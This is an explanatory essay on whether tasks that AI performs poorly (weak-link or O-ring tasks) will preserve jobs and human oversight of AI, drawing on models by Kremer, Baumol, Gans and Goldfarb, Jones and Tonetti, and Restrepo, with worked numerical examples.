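# Weakest-Link Tasks as a Lasting Basis for Human Oversight of AI

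## The claim and the economics behind it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to understand what an AI system is doing, to judge it, and to stop or change it. Regulators and companies usually try to secure it by requiring a person to review or approve what the system produces. Another argument, drawn from the economics of production, is that some oversight will arise without any such requirement. Making almost anything takes many steps. AI does some of them badly, and one badly done step can hold back the whole. As long as people do those steps, firms and governments will need them, and because they are indispensable, they will keep some control over the AI systems they work beside.

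That claim packs together four statements, and each can be false while the others are true.

1. Some step in the process is essential: if it goes badly, the output suffers however well the other steps go.
2. A person does that step, because AI does it poorly or because law or custom keeps it for people.
3. The arrangement lasts, even as AI improves and firms reorganise their work.
4. Doing the step puts the person in a position to understand the AI system, judge it, and stop or change it.

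Economists have theories and data on essential steps, who does them and how long they keep doing them. The economic models described below cover wages, prices and quantities. They don't show whether doing an essential step gives people oversight of AI, which depends on knowledge and authority inside organisations.

### Tasks and how they substitute for one another

To fill a prescription, a pharmacy has to read the doctor's order, check the drug and dose against the patient's other medicines, count the tablets, label the bottle, and hand it over with advice. Economists call each of these steps a task, which either a person or a machine may do. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes production in general this way, with technology deciding which tasks go to which workers or machines. In the paper, automation means that equipment or software takes over a task people used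 to do, as when the pharmacy buys a tablet counter. Technology can also create new tasks for people, and both changes matter for pay. Across 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, the paper finds that a group losing 10% of its tasks to automation saw its relative wage fall by 12%, while 10% more new tasks went with a relative wage 8.5% higher.

For counting tablets, the machine and the assistant are substitutes, so more of one means less need for the other. Counting and checking are complements. A faster counter doesn't catch dangerous doses, but it makes the pharmacist's checking more valuable because more bottles need to be checked. Imas points out in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that popular indices of "exposure" to AI ignore this. They add up the tasks AI could help with as though the tasks were independent, and readers then assume that 80% of a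 job will disappear if it is 80% exposed.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the proportions in which a producer uses two tasks when their relative price changes by 1%. A standard formula shows why the value 1 is a dividing line. Let A be the amount of counting the pharmacy can do and B the amount of checking, and let output be

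Y = [½A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. If counting then becomes ten times faster, output rises to about 4.3 when σ is 2, and keeps rising as counting speeds up. When σ is 0.5, output rises to about 1.8 and can never pass 2, even with infinitely fast counting. If checking stops altogether, output falls to zero when σ is 0.5, but the pharmacy still produces some output when σ is 2. When σ is exactly 1, a missing task still reduces output to zero, but faster counting can raise output with no upper limit. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) identifies "weak links" with σ below 1. A weak-link task is therefore an essential task whose poor performance limits total output however well people or machines do the rest.

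A related idea is named after O-rings, the seals blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to failed O-rings in one joint of the right-hand booster rocket and found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

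Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used the accident as a model for ordinary production, in which a mistake in any one of many tasks can destroy most of a product's value. A company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting can still fail because of bad marketing. In O-ring production, the qualities of all the tasks multiply. If the pharmacy does each of its five tasks correctly 99% of the time, about 95% of prescriptions are filled correctly. If one task drops to 50%, only about 48% are. Quantity does not make up for quality, since two mediocre chefs cannot replace a good one. Kremer wanted to explain differences in wages between countries and firms. The argument about AI and jobs starts from later work in which economists replaced some of the workers in the model with machines.

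### Why slow work takes a growing share of spending

An older idea supports the expectation that people's remaining tasks will be well paid. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divided the economy into activities in which output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and activities in which it hardly can. Five musicians playing a half-hour quintet put in two and a half hours of labour, and no invention will reduce that without spoiling the performance. Wages in the two kinds of work have to move roughly together, because people can change jobs. If output per hour and wages in factories both rise by 2% a year, the labour cost of a factory good stays the same, while that of the concert rises by 2% a year without limit. Economists came to call this the cost disease.

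Its effect on spending depends on demand. If buyers keep to the same mix of concerts and factory goods, and half of all workers start in each activity, Baumol's equations put two-thirds of the workforce in the slow activity after about 35 years of 2% growth and four-fifths after 70. The slow activity's share of spending rises by the same amount, since wages are the only cost in the model. If buyers instead keep their spending shares fixed, the slow activity's share of the workforce doesn't grow, and its output shrinks towards nothing relative to the other's. Baumol thought that something like this had already happened to great country houses and hand-worked furniture.

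Applied to AI, the model has productivity rising quickly in the tasks machines do and slowly in the tasks people do. The pharmacist's check would eventually make up most of the cost of a prescription. That is a reason to expect pharmacists to be paid well, but it gives the owner just as much reason to look for a way to do without them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In their model, the cost disease reduces this gain only slightly if buyers switch easily between industries' products, or if labour and capital move freely.

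### Why a task stays with people

People still do some tasks, here called residual tasks, for several reasons. A pharmacist may keep checking doses because software misses problems that a person notices. Even if the software works well, the law may require a licensed pharmacist's approval. The pharmacy's owner may want a named professional to answer for mistakes if a patient sues. Some customers prefer to hear about their medicines from a person.

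Better software removes the need for a person only where the person was needed because the software was weak. Where the law reserves a task for people, the need lasts until legislators or regulators change the law, which may happen before the machines are good enough or long after. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), which draws on interviews, contains an example of each. A participant speaking about the energy industry expected that, as confidence in a system grew, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". In a defence-surveillance case, national law makes people responsible for lethal decisions, so they cannot merely supervise, however capable the technology is.

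Liability becomes a weaker reason to keep a human involved once courts and insurers accept a machine's decision. Baumol had customer preference in mind when he wrote about services in which the labour is itself the product, such as teaching and live music. That preference may last, but customers have to pay for it, and Baumol noted that the mass media had already produced close substitutes for live concerts.

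The reason a person keeps a task matters for oversight as well as for jobs. A person who keeps it because AI is bad at it can see what the system gets wrong, but one who keeps it only because the law requires a human may know less than the system and still have the formal right to refuse.

### A wage, leverage and oversight

A job made up of residual tasks, a retained role, can bring its holder three different things. The obvious one is a wage. Another is leverage, the ability to win concessions by withholding work that others need. The last is oversight in the sense given at the start. (Some writers use the word more narrowly. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for limits and interventions that operate before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance and for review after the fact. The broader sense takes in both.)

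A role can easily provide a wage without bargaining power or oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mention the annotator who repeatedly labels training examples that a learning system selects because its predictions for them are least certain. The process needs those labels, so someone is paid to supply them. But if many other people can do the same labelling, an annotator gains nothing by refusing, because the firm gives the work to someone else. Labelling individual pictures also teaches the annotator little about what the finished system will do, and provides no means of stopping it.

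Baum and Laux use the annotator to introduce a more general distinction. In some processes a person is a gate, and no decision comes out without that person's contribution. In others the person is a switch, who can step in to prevent, alter or override the result of a process that otherwise runs by itself. Weak-link workers are gates. Much of what people mean by oversight is the role of a switch, and someone in that role may contribute nothing to normal output and so never show up as a weak link. Whether a process needs a person is therefore a separate question from whether that person can correct it. Baum and Laux add that a switch must also have the capacity, information and authority to intervene.

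Gate and switch are easiest to confuse when a signature is compulsory. Nothing can proceed without the signature, but it may be a rubber stamp, an approval that almost never changes the outcome because the approver lacks time, information, skill or authority. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include people "to check a box" but make no provision for their independent judgement.

The Challenger launch had signatures of this kind. NASA's procedure began with contractors certifying in writing that their parts were ready to fly. Thiokol, which made the boosters, signed a certificate on 9 January 1986 that did not mention the O-ring problem. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying at temperatures below 53°F (about 12°C). Their managers first backed them and then reversed the recommendation. The engineers, who understood the weak link, could not stop the launch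 themselves, and according to the Presidential Commission, the officials who made the final decision knew neither of the original recommendation nor that the engineers still objected.

Managers may also see employment and oversight as separate questions. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which about 1,200 managers considered jobs with simpler or more complex tasks. Task complexity affected their estimates of how likely AI was to replace the worker considerably more than it affected how important they considered human judgement of AI output. The jobs were hypothetical, so the results show what managers think rather than what firms do.

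### Who finds the claim attractive, and who doubts it

The full claim, that people will oversee AI because they do the weakest-link tasks, appears most openly in writing for investors and executives. Livewire Markets' *O-Ring theory* foresees workers who direct AI and become "the critical quality control point in an otherwise automated chain". Parra Moyano (2026), in *How to embrace AI's infinite possibilities*, published by the business school IMD, argues that AI "cannot operate without humans" because someone with an intention has to start it. The claim is attractive because, if it is right, ordinary commercial self-interest keeps people in charge.

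Others defend part of the claim. British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* argues that tasks are grouped into jobs because doing them together makes each more productive, so waged work could survive even if AI were better at every task. That argument concerns employment rather than oversight. In *Keep humans in the loop*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, McKernon and Shovelain argue that institutions full of people stay better aligned with human welfare, because people care about one another and object to harm. Their condition is that those people have some influence over the institution, which the economic argument would need to show.

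Jones (2026) is a leading proponent of weak links as an economic force, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes a narrower claim than that they will preserve human oversight. Computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert, and Jones expects such bottlenecks to slow AI's effect on growth. Jones also warns that weak links may make AI's risks arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm.

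People who expect fast progress in AI often doubt that the weak links will last long. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI researchers' much larger ones to disagreement over how long the links will last. For example, growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, but in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30%.

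Another group accepts that people will stay in the process but doubts that they will oversee it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI weakens the skills people need to check it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies mandating human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies require. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), on policing, finds a contradiction in pairing AI with human review, because careful review takes up the time and expertise that the AI was supposed to free.

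Some of those who worry most about people losing their place in production worry because they think being needed matters politically. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) lists democratic stability among the things that an end to labour scarcity would strain. This concern is close to the gradual disempowerment argument that people lose influence over institutions as those institutions stop depending on their work.

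## Why one poorly automated task can keep a worker in a job

People can oversee AI through their jobs only if they still have jobs. If AI already does most of the tasks in a job adequately, whether the firm still wants the worker depends on how much the quality of one task affects the value of the rest. Kremer's O-ring production function expresses this dependence mathematically.

### How quality compounds

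Kremer writes a firm's expected output as

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B.

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker on each for simplicity. Each q is a worker's quality, the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or someone who always leaves a flaw that lowers its value by 5%. The amount of capital is k, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to it. B is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone did their task perfectly. Kremer assumes that one worker's mistakes are independent of another's.

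Because the qualities multiply, small differences in quality matter more as the number of tasks grows. Twenty tasks done at a quality of 0.99 preserve about 82% of the product's value, while twenty done at 0.95 preserve about 36%. A workforce that is 4% better at each task therefore produces more than twice as much. In Kremer's model, if capital plays no part, the better workers also earn more than twice the wage.

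Because the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, the value of doing one task well depends on how well all the others are done. If quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from improving any other task. Better work on the other tasks raises that gain. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, though he acknowledges other explanations, such as pressure for fair pay within a firm. By the same reasoning, a person's work should become more valuable as the machines doing the other tasks improve.

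### Moving the worker's time

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, give all the tasks to one worker with a fixed amount of time and let the firm hand some of them to machines. Imas sets out the algebra. The worker has h hours for n tasks, and the quality of a task is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity. A machine does a task at quality θ (theta) for a rent of r. Without machines, the worker divides the time equally and output is

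(ah/n)ⁿ.

Once machines take over k tasks, the worker has h/(n−k) hours for each of the others, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k).

A pharmacist who no longer counts tablets can spend longer checking each dose, and the better check raises the value of everything else that goes into the prescription. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

The machine does not have to be as good as the person for this to pay. Comparing the two expressions shows that output rises whenever θ is greater than

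(ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k).

The first factor, ah/n, is the quality the worker achieved on each task before automation. With four tasks and one machine, the second factor is about 0.42, so a machine that does its task less than half as well as the worker did can still raise output, because the worker then does the other three tasks better.

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from the model. First, analyzing tasks one at a time is incomplete, because automating one task changes the gain from automating the next. Second, firms may have to automate several tasks at once, so adoption can jump even while the machines improve smoothly. Third, a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because the machines' output raises the value of the tasks the worker keeps.

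### An example with four tasks

This example uses invented numbers and is not from Gans and Goldfarb's paper. A worker has two hours to make a product that takes four tasks. The quality of a task equals the hours the worker spends on it, up to a maximum of 1, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality m. With m at 0.6, output is as follows.

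| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5⁴ | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67³ × 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1 | 1² × 0.6² | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2 (only 1 is useful) | 1 × 0.6³ | 0.22 |
| 4 | none | 0.6⁴ | 0.13 |

The firm does best by automating two tasks and keeping the worker on the other two. An exposure index would rate this job as completely exposed, since the machine can do every task in it. Yet the worker still works both hours, and output is almost six times what it was.

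The second machine adds more output than the first, 0.18 against 0.12, because it frees enough time for the worker to do both remaining tasks perfectly. If each machine costs 0.13, in the same units as output, buying one loses money, but buying two costs 0.26 and adds 0.30. A manager who judged the purchases separately would see a loss on the first machine and stop there. At that price, the firm buys nothing while m is below about 0.57 and then buys two machines together, so it never buys exactly one, whatever the value of m.

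To see what the worker is worth, suppose the machines are free. Once m is above about 0.3, the best the firm can do with the worker is to automate two tasks, which gives m². Without the worker, it gets m⁴. The worker therefore adds

m² − m⁴.

| Machine quality m | Output with the worker | Output without | Worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| no machine | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
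| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The worker's contribution peaks at 0.25, when m² is one half and m is about 0.71. Better machines raise output more with the worker than without until that point, and less afterward, because full automation applies the improvement to four tasks instead of two. When m goes from 0.90 to 0.99, output rises by 0.17 with the worker and by 0.30 without.

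The fraction of output the firm would lose without the worker falls throughout this range. Having the worker multiplies output by 2.8 when m is 0.6, by 2 at the peak, and by 1.02 when m is 0.99. The worker's absolute contribution still grows for a while because the whole product is becoming more valuable. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation is credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may be contributing more while the firm's alternative is also improving.

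### How a wage turns a slow decline into a dismissal

Now suppose the firm pays the worker 0.05. Even with no machine the worker produces 0.06, so the job exists from the start. The firm keeps the job as long as the worker adds more than the wage, until m reaches about 0.973. The worker adds 0.056 and stays when m is 0.97, but adds only 0.038 when m is 0.98, so the firm then automates all four tasks.

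From m = 0.3 to m = 0.97, the worker does the same two tasks for the same two hours, so the worker can't tell from hours or duties that the job is about to end. The firm never stops at three automated tasks, because a third machine would lower output while the wage stayed the same. Automating the last two together saves the wage. Imas similarly argues that if automating a task costs $10 million, a firm has much more reason to automate the only manual task left in a job than one of twenty, because only then can it save the salary.

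A higher wage leads the firm to dismiss the worker sooner. A worker who negotiates 0.20 when m is around 0.7, where their value peaks, is still worth employing, but if the wage cannot come down again, the job ends when m reaches about 0.85. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study, across the economy, the gap between what some workers earn and what they could earn elsewhere. In their framework, this gap distorts firms' decisions about whom to hire and what to automate.

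If the wage can fall, it falls before the job disappears. The worker might accept less and less as m rises, until another job pays better. The threat of automation alone may be enough to lower wages. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model an economy in which the possibility of automation weakens workers' bargaining position and holds down wages, even if firms never install the machines. A job can therefore last a long time while paying less than we would expect from the worker's contribution.

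Machines cost money, which sets a minimum on the worker's value. If the machine rents for r per task, employing the worker saves two rents, so the worker contributes m² − m⁴ + 2r, or just 2r when the machine is perfect. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same result for a whole economy by considering what would be lost if people stopped working. The value of their work grows with output while they are a bottleneck, but once machines can do everything, it equals the cost of the computing it saves. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, likewise find that total wages rise and then fall as machines take over more of the economy's tasks.

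### Where the assumptions matter

The example relies on several assumptions, and changing them can move the dismissal a long way in either direction.

The example assumes that the worker can do the remaining tasks as well as anyone could. Workers can easily shift time between tasks, but they may not be able to shift talent. Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast discussion of Kremer's paper, compare this with a version of basketball in which height no longer matters and a tall player can't convert the spare height into agility. If the worker in the example can never do a task at better than 0.8, a wage of 0.05 stops being worth paying when m is about 0.74, rather than 0.97. If instead extra hours kept improving a task without limit, the worker could put both hours into one task and reach a quality of 2. The same rise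 and fall would follow, but full automation would match the worker only when the machine also reached 2.

The worker's total time is also less fixed than the model assumes. Suppose the worker takes the time saved as rest and still gives each remaining task half an hour. Automating two tasks at m = 0.6 then raises output from 0.06 to only 0.09, compared with 0.36 if the worker puts the saved time into the remaining tasks. Most of the gain in the example therefore depends on how the worker uses that time. Some workers instead work longer. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans considers O-ring jobs in which people put unpaid hours into tasks they enjoy. Because the employer cannot easily stop them, limiting those hours becomes an additional reason to automate the tasks.

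There is some evidence that workers do move their effort. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés and job postings to identify which AI applications American firms were developing between 2010 and 2023, and matched them to the tasks in each occupation. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for those firms to adopt, and the researchers used this difference to separate cause from coincidence. When an occupation's average exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When that exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%.

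We would expect that second figure if people shift their time to the tasks AI has left them. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast a tool that files academics' expense reports, which frees time for other work, with the automatic telephone exchange, which took over most of what operators did. However, the data mostly predate generative AI and cover employment rather than how people spent their hours. Gans lists the time spent on each task before and after adoption among the data that researchers still need.

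The calculation depends even more on the tasks being independent. Multiplying 0.6 by itself assumes that failing at one task doesn't change a machine's chance of succeeding at another. If the same software does every task, one misunderstanding may spoil them all. In the extreme case, where it does either all its tasks correctly or none, two automated tasks succeed 60% of the time and so do four. The worker then adds nothing at any value of m. Real systems fall somewhere between independence and this extreme, so m² − m⁴ probably overstates the worker's contribution wherever a machine's errors tend to occur together.

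Tasks can also depend on each other through learning. Fradkin's example is a podcast transcript, which is hard to edit well unless you took part in the conversation. Trammell shows in *Workflows and Automation* that automating the first few tasks in such a cluster adds little or no output, because workers still do some of those tasks to stay good at the rest. Automating the last few brings the larger gain, because nobody needs the practice any more. This makes partial automation less attractive than in the four-task example and gives firms another reason to go from little automation to a lot.

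The example also treats m as outside the firm's control. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) instead lets firms choose how accurate an AI system to pay for, and the result can be no automation, partial automation or full automation. In the four-task case, once m is above 0.71, a firm that intends to dismiss the worker has more reason to pay for accuracy, because it will use the better machine for all four tasks. Plans to automate fully and investment in better machines can then reinforce each other.

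Workers may also improve the machine's performance, for instance by giving it clearer instructions. If the worker's presence raises m from 0.90 to 0.95 on the two automated tasks, the worker adds 0.25 instead of 0.15. This larger contribution lasts only while the improvement depends on the worker being there. If the firm can record and reuse the worker's instructions, the fully automated process improves too.

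Finally, the model holds the set of tasks in a job fixed. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) analyses how costly it is to separate those tasks. In a strong bundle, employers cannot divide the tasks among different workers or machines, so AI helps with the job but the person stays. In a weak bundle, AI takes over some tasks and the job narrows. This reduces demand for labour unless lower prices increase sales enough to offset it.

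In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) identifies lost context as the main drawback of splitting a job, because each person who takes on part of the work has to reconstruct what others did before. Machines with standardised interfaces make that easier and so tend to split jobs. Gans also finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to supply the automated task. A radiologist might keep a job because reading scans and advising physicians belong together, but the hospital could instead have a senior clinician give the advice and a specialist monitor the AI, in which case the person who knows the patients would no longer be the one overseeing the machine.

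### Employment without authority

Even when its assumptions hold, the model explains why a firm keeps a worker on a given product, not how many workers it keeps. In the example at m = 0.6, each worker produces 5.8 times as much as before. A firm with 100 workers would need only 17 or 18 to make the same output, and would keep all 100 only if customers bought 5.8 times as much. Imas therefore treats demand as one of the two main influences on job losses. The other is the number of tasks in a job. On this account, long-haul truck drivers are at greater risk than management consultants, despite scoring lower on many exposure indices, because most of a driver's job is one task.

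Gans applies the question of demand to lawyers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10%. For lawyers, that could mean more time on strategy and a better service that attracts more clients, or it could mean less legal work and fewer lawyers. Pay and employment may move in opposite directions. If software removes routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's job, the remaining work is harder, so those who can do it may earn more while fewer people qualify.

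The model also does not guarantee that labour will keep its share of income across the economy. The economist Tyler Cowen, introducing the paper in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, wrote that "the share of labor is unlikely to collapse", but the abstract he quotes contains a weaker claim, that labour income can rise under partial automation. In the four-task example, labour income can rise until the machine becomes good enough at every task.

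The model does not include authority. The firm decides which tasks to automate and when to dismiss the worker, who decides only how to divide the hours. At m = 0.6, the worker does two tasks perfectly while the machine gets both of its tasks right only 36% of the time, and the worker has no way to notice this or to stop the machine. A worker who packs the boxes adds the same amount, m² − m⁴, as one who decides whether the product is safe to ship.

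## What tasks that resist automation do to the whole economy

A single firm takes wages and prices as given, but automation across a whole economy changes what the remaining tasks are worth, where displaced workers look for jobs and how quickly further automation arrives. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) combined these effects in one model, fitted it to American data going back to 1950 and projected it forward. They call the March 2026 version preliminary, and several of its figures differ from those they gave in January.

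### The model

Total output Y combines many tasks:

Y = Z × [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ below 1.

Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, the α's measure how important each task is, and Z stands for anything else that makes the economy more productive. The formula extends the pharmacy example from two tasks, counting and checking, to any number. Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever does it more cheaply.

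Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to growth at the moment of the switch, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's at theirs. If firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth since then in total factor productivity (output growth that doesn't come from adding workers or equipment).

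By the same estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Labour's share of income moved much less, from 65% in 1950 to 67% in 2000 and 58% in 2023. When machines take over a task, the income from it passes from workers to the machines' owners. When machines then get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become so cheap that their share of spending falls, which is the counterpart of Baumol's cost disease. From 1950 to 2000 the two effects roughly cancelled out, and machines took over more than half of the tasks people still did in 1950 with almost no change in labour's share.

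### What infinitely productive machines would add

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all spending, and nothing else changes. Raise both sides of the production function to the power (σ−1)/σ, and the right-hand side becomes a sum with one term per task. In competitive markets, each term's fraction of that sum equals the task's share of spending. The power is negative because σ is below 1, so a task's term shrinks to zero as the amount of the task goes to infinity. The sum falls to (1−s) of what it was, and undoing the power gives

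new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table shows new output as a multiple of old output.

| Tasks done with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of labour's work (s = 1/3) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| Nearly everything (s = 95%) | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of σ. At that value, infinite software would add less than 1% to output. Jones gives 2% in talks, which is the result for σ = 0.5. Labour receives about two-thirds of American income, and the second row assumes that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely on a computer. The March version gives a gain of 18%, but the formula gives 19%.

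All the income then goes to the tasks that are still scarce. In the second row, with σ at 0.3, capital and the workers whose tasks are still scarce each start with a third of income and end with half of a total that is 19% larger. Those workers earn 78% more. The remaining workers earn nothing from their old tasks, and labour's total income falls by 11%.

The displaced workers would look for other jobs. Suppose there are as many of them as there are other workers, and they all move into the remaining work and do it just as well. By the same production function, output would be 48% above its old level. But even though the remaining work is essential to the economy, the people doing it would be so plentiful relative to the existing equipment that labour's share of income would drop to about 17%, at least until firms built more equipment.

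### Three long-run outcomes

The formula treats the list of automated tasks as fixed, but the list keeps growing. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how well machines do them compared with people, and examine what happens at the end of the ranking where machines compare worst.

If machines never become productive at some tasks, say the last 5%, people will always do those tasks. Everything else becomes abundant, and labour's share of income approaches 100%. Growth slows to the rate at which people themselves get better at the work, which the authors set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. None of these involves supervising an AI system, so people could earn almost all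 the income in such an economy without having any say in how the machines run.

If machines eventually do every task more cheaply than people, labour's share of income tends to zero. Growth also explodes, because slow tasks no longer hold back output and machines help to produce more and better machines.

In a case between these two, machines come ever closer to the last task but never manage to do it. People's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and labour's share of income can settle at a steady level. In the paper's simulation, labour's share stays a little under two-thirds, close to its current level.

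### Why growth and wages do not reveal the outcome

Jones and Tonetti run all three cases at two speeds. In the slower run, AI continues the pattern of past automation in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The corresponding figure is 19% in the January version and 15% in Jones's slides from May.

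The faster run has machines everywhere improving as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people have to do some essential tasks forever. (Something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or materials, would presumably intervene first.)

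At the slower speed, growth looks much the same on all three paths for about 75 years, until around the end of the century, whether people keep some tasks forever or lose every one. The paths look alike because the authors fit the model to tasks that machines have already taken over, and little can be learned from those about the last few. The authors choose how each path ends, and say that the historical data do not necessarily determine it.

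Wages are no better a guide than growth. Labour's share of income held steady between 1950 and 2000 while machines more than doubled their share of the tasks, so a steady share today fits any of the three outcomes. At the faster speed, the paths diverge within decades, but only as the economy nears the last tasks. Present growth and wage data therefore cannot show whether the last human tasks are permanent. That evidence has to come from the tasks themselves and from how quickly machines are learning to do them.

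### If computing power can do any task

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite result to the permanent weak link. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing. The amount of work done of a given kind is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is human labour, Q is the computing devoted to that work, and α is the computing needed to replicate one unit of human labour. Some kinds of work may have an enormous α, but none has an infinite one. Total computing grows without limit.

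Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when the economy does ever more of that work or values it ever more highly. Other work is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing while the amount and value of that work stay limited. The main result is that computers end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, everything else would expand along with computing while this work stood still. The growing scarcity of this weak-link work would raise its value until automating it was worthwhile, even if that took a great deal of computing.

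After that point, people and computers no longer multiply each other's output. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is simply

Y = A × (total computing + computing that people's work saves),

where A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker can earn no more than the cost of the computing that would do the same job. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second. Several billion brains come to less than 10²⁸, compared with about 10²¹ for all of today's computers and possibly 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. Labour's share of income tends to zero. These figures also show how far off the limit may be, since at the top of that range computing would have to grow several million times over just to equal humanity's brains.

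People may keep some supplementary work because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo tentatively counts crafts, hospitality and judicial work as supplementary, and lists decision-making, policing and national security among the possible bottlenecks. If that sorting is right, people would lose the tasks that growth depends on, though some might still work in jobs the economy could do without, such as judging. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped, but that people would not be missed in a world with AGI.

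The model gives another reason not to rely on high wages as a sign that a task will stay with humans. When the pace of automation depends on better algorithms rather than more computing power, workers whose tasks machines still can't do may earn a large premium. That premium vanishes when an algorithm for the last of those tasks arrives, so pay can be highest just before the task is automated.

Whether labour's share ends at 100% or at zero therefore depends on whether some essential task can never be automated. Jones and Tonetti allow for such a task, while Restrepo assumes from the start that there is none. Restrepo applies this to physical work, assuming that computers can control whatever machinery a task requires. He also applies it to care work, assuming that enough computing can make up for the missing human touch.

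Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, challenges the assumption about physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines, while mathematics and logic are comparatively easy for them. Bara lets some essential physical tasks have an infinite α, so people do those tasks forever and labour keeps a positive share of income.

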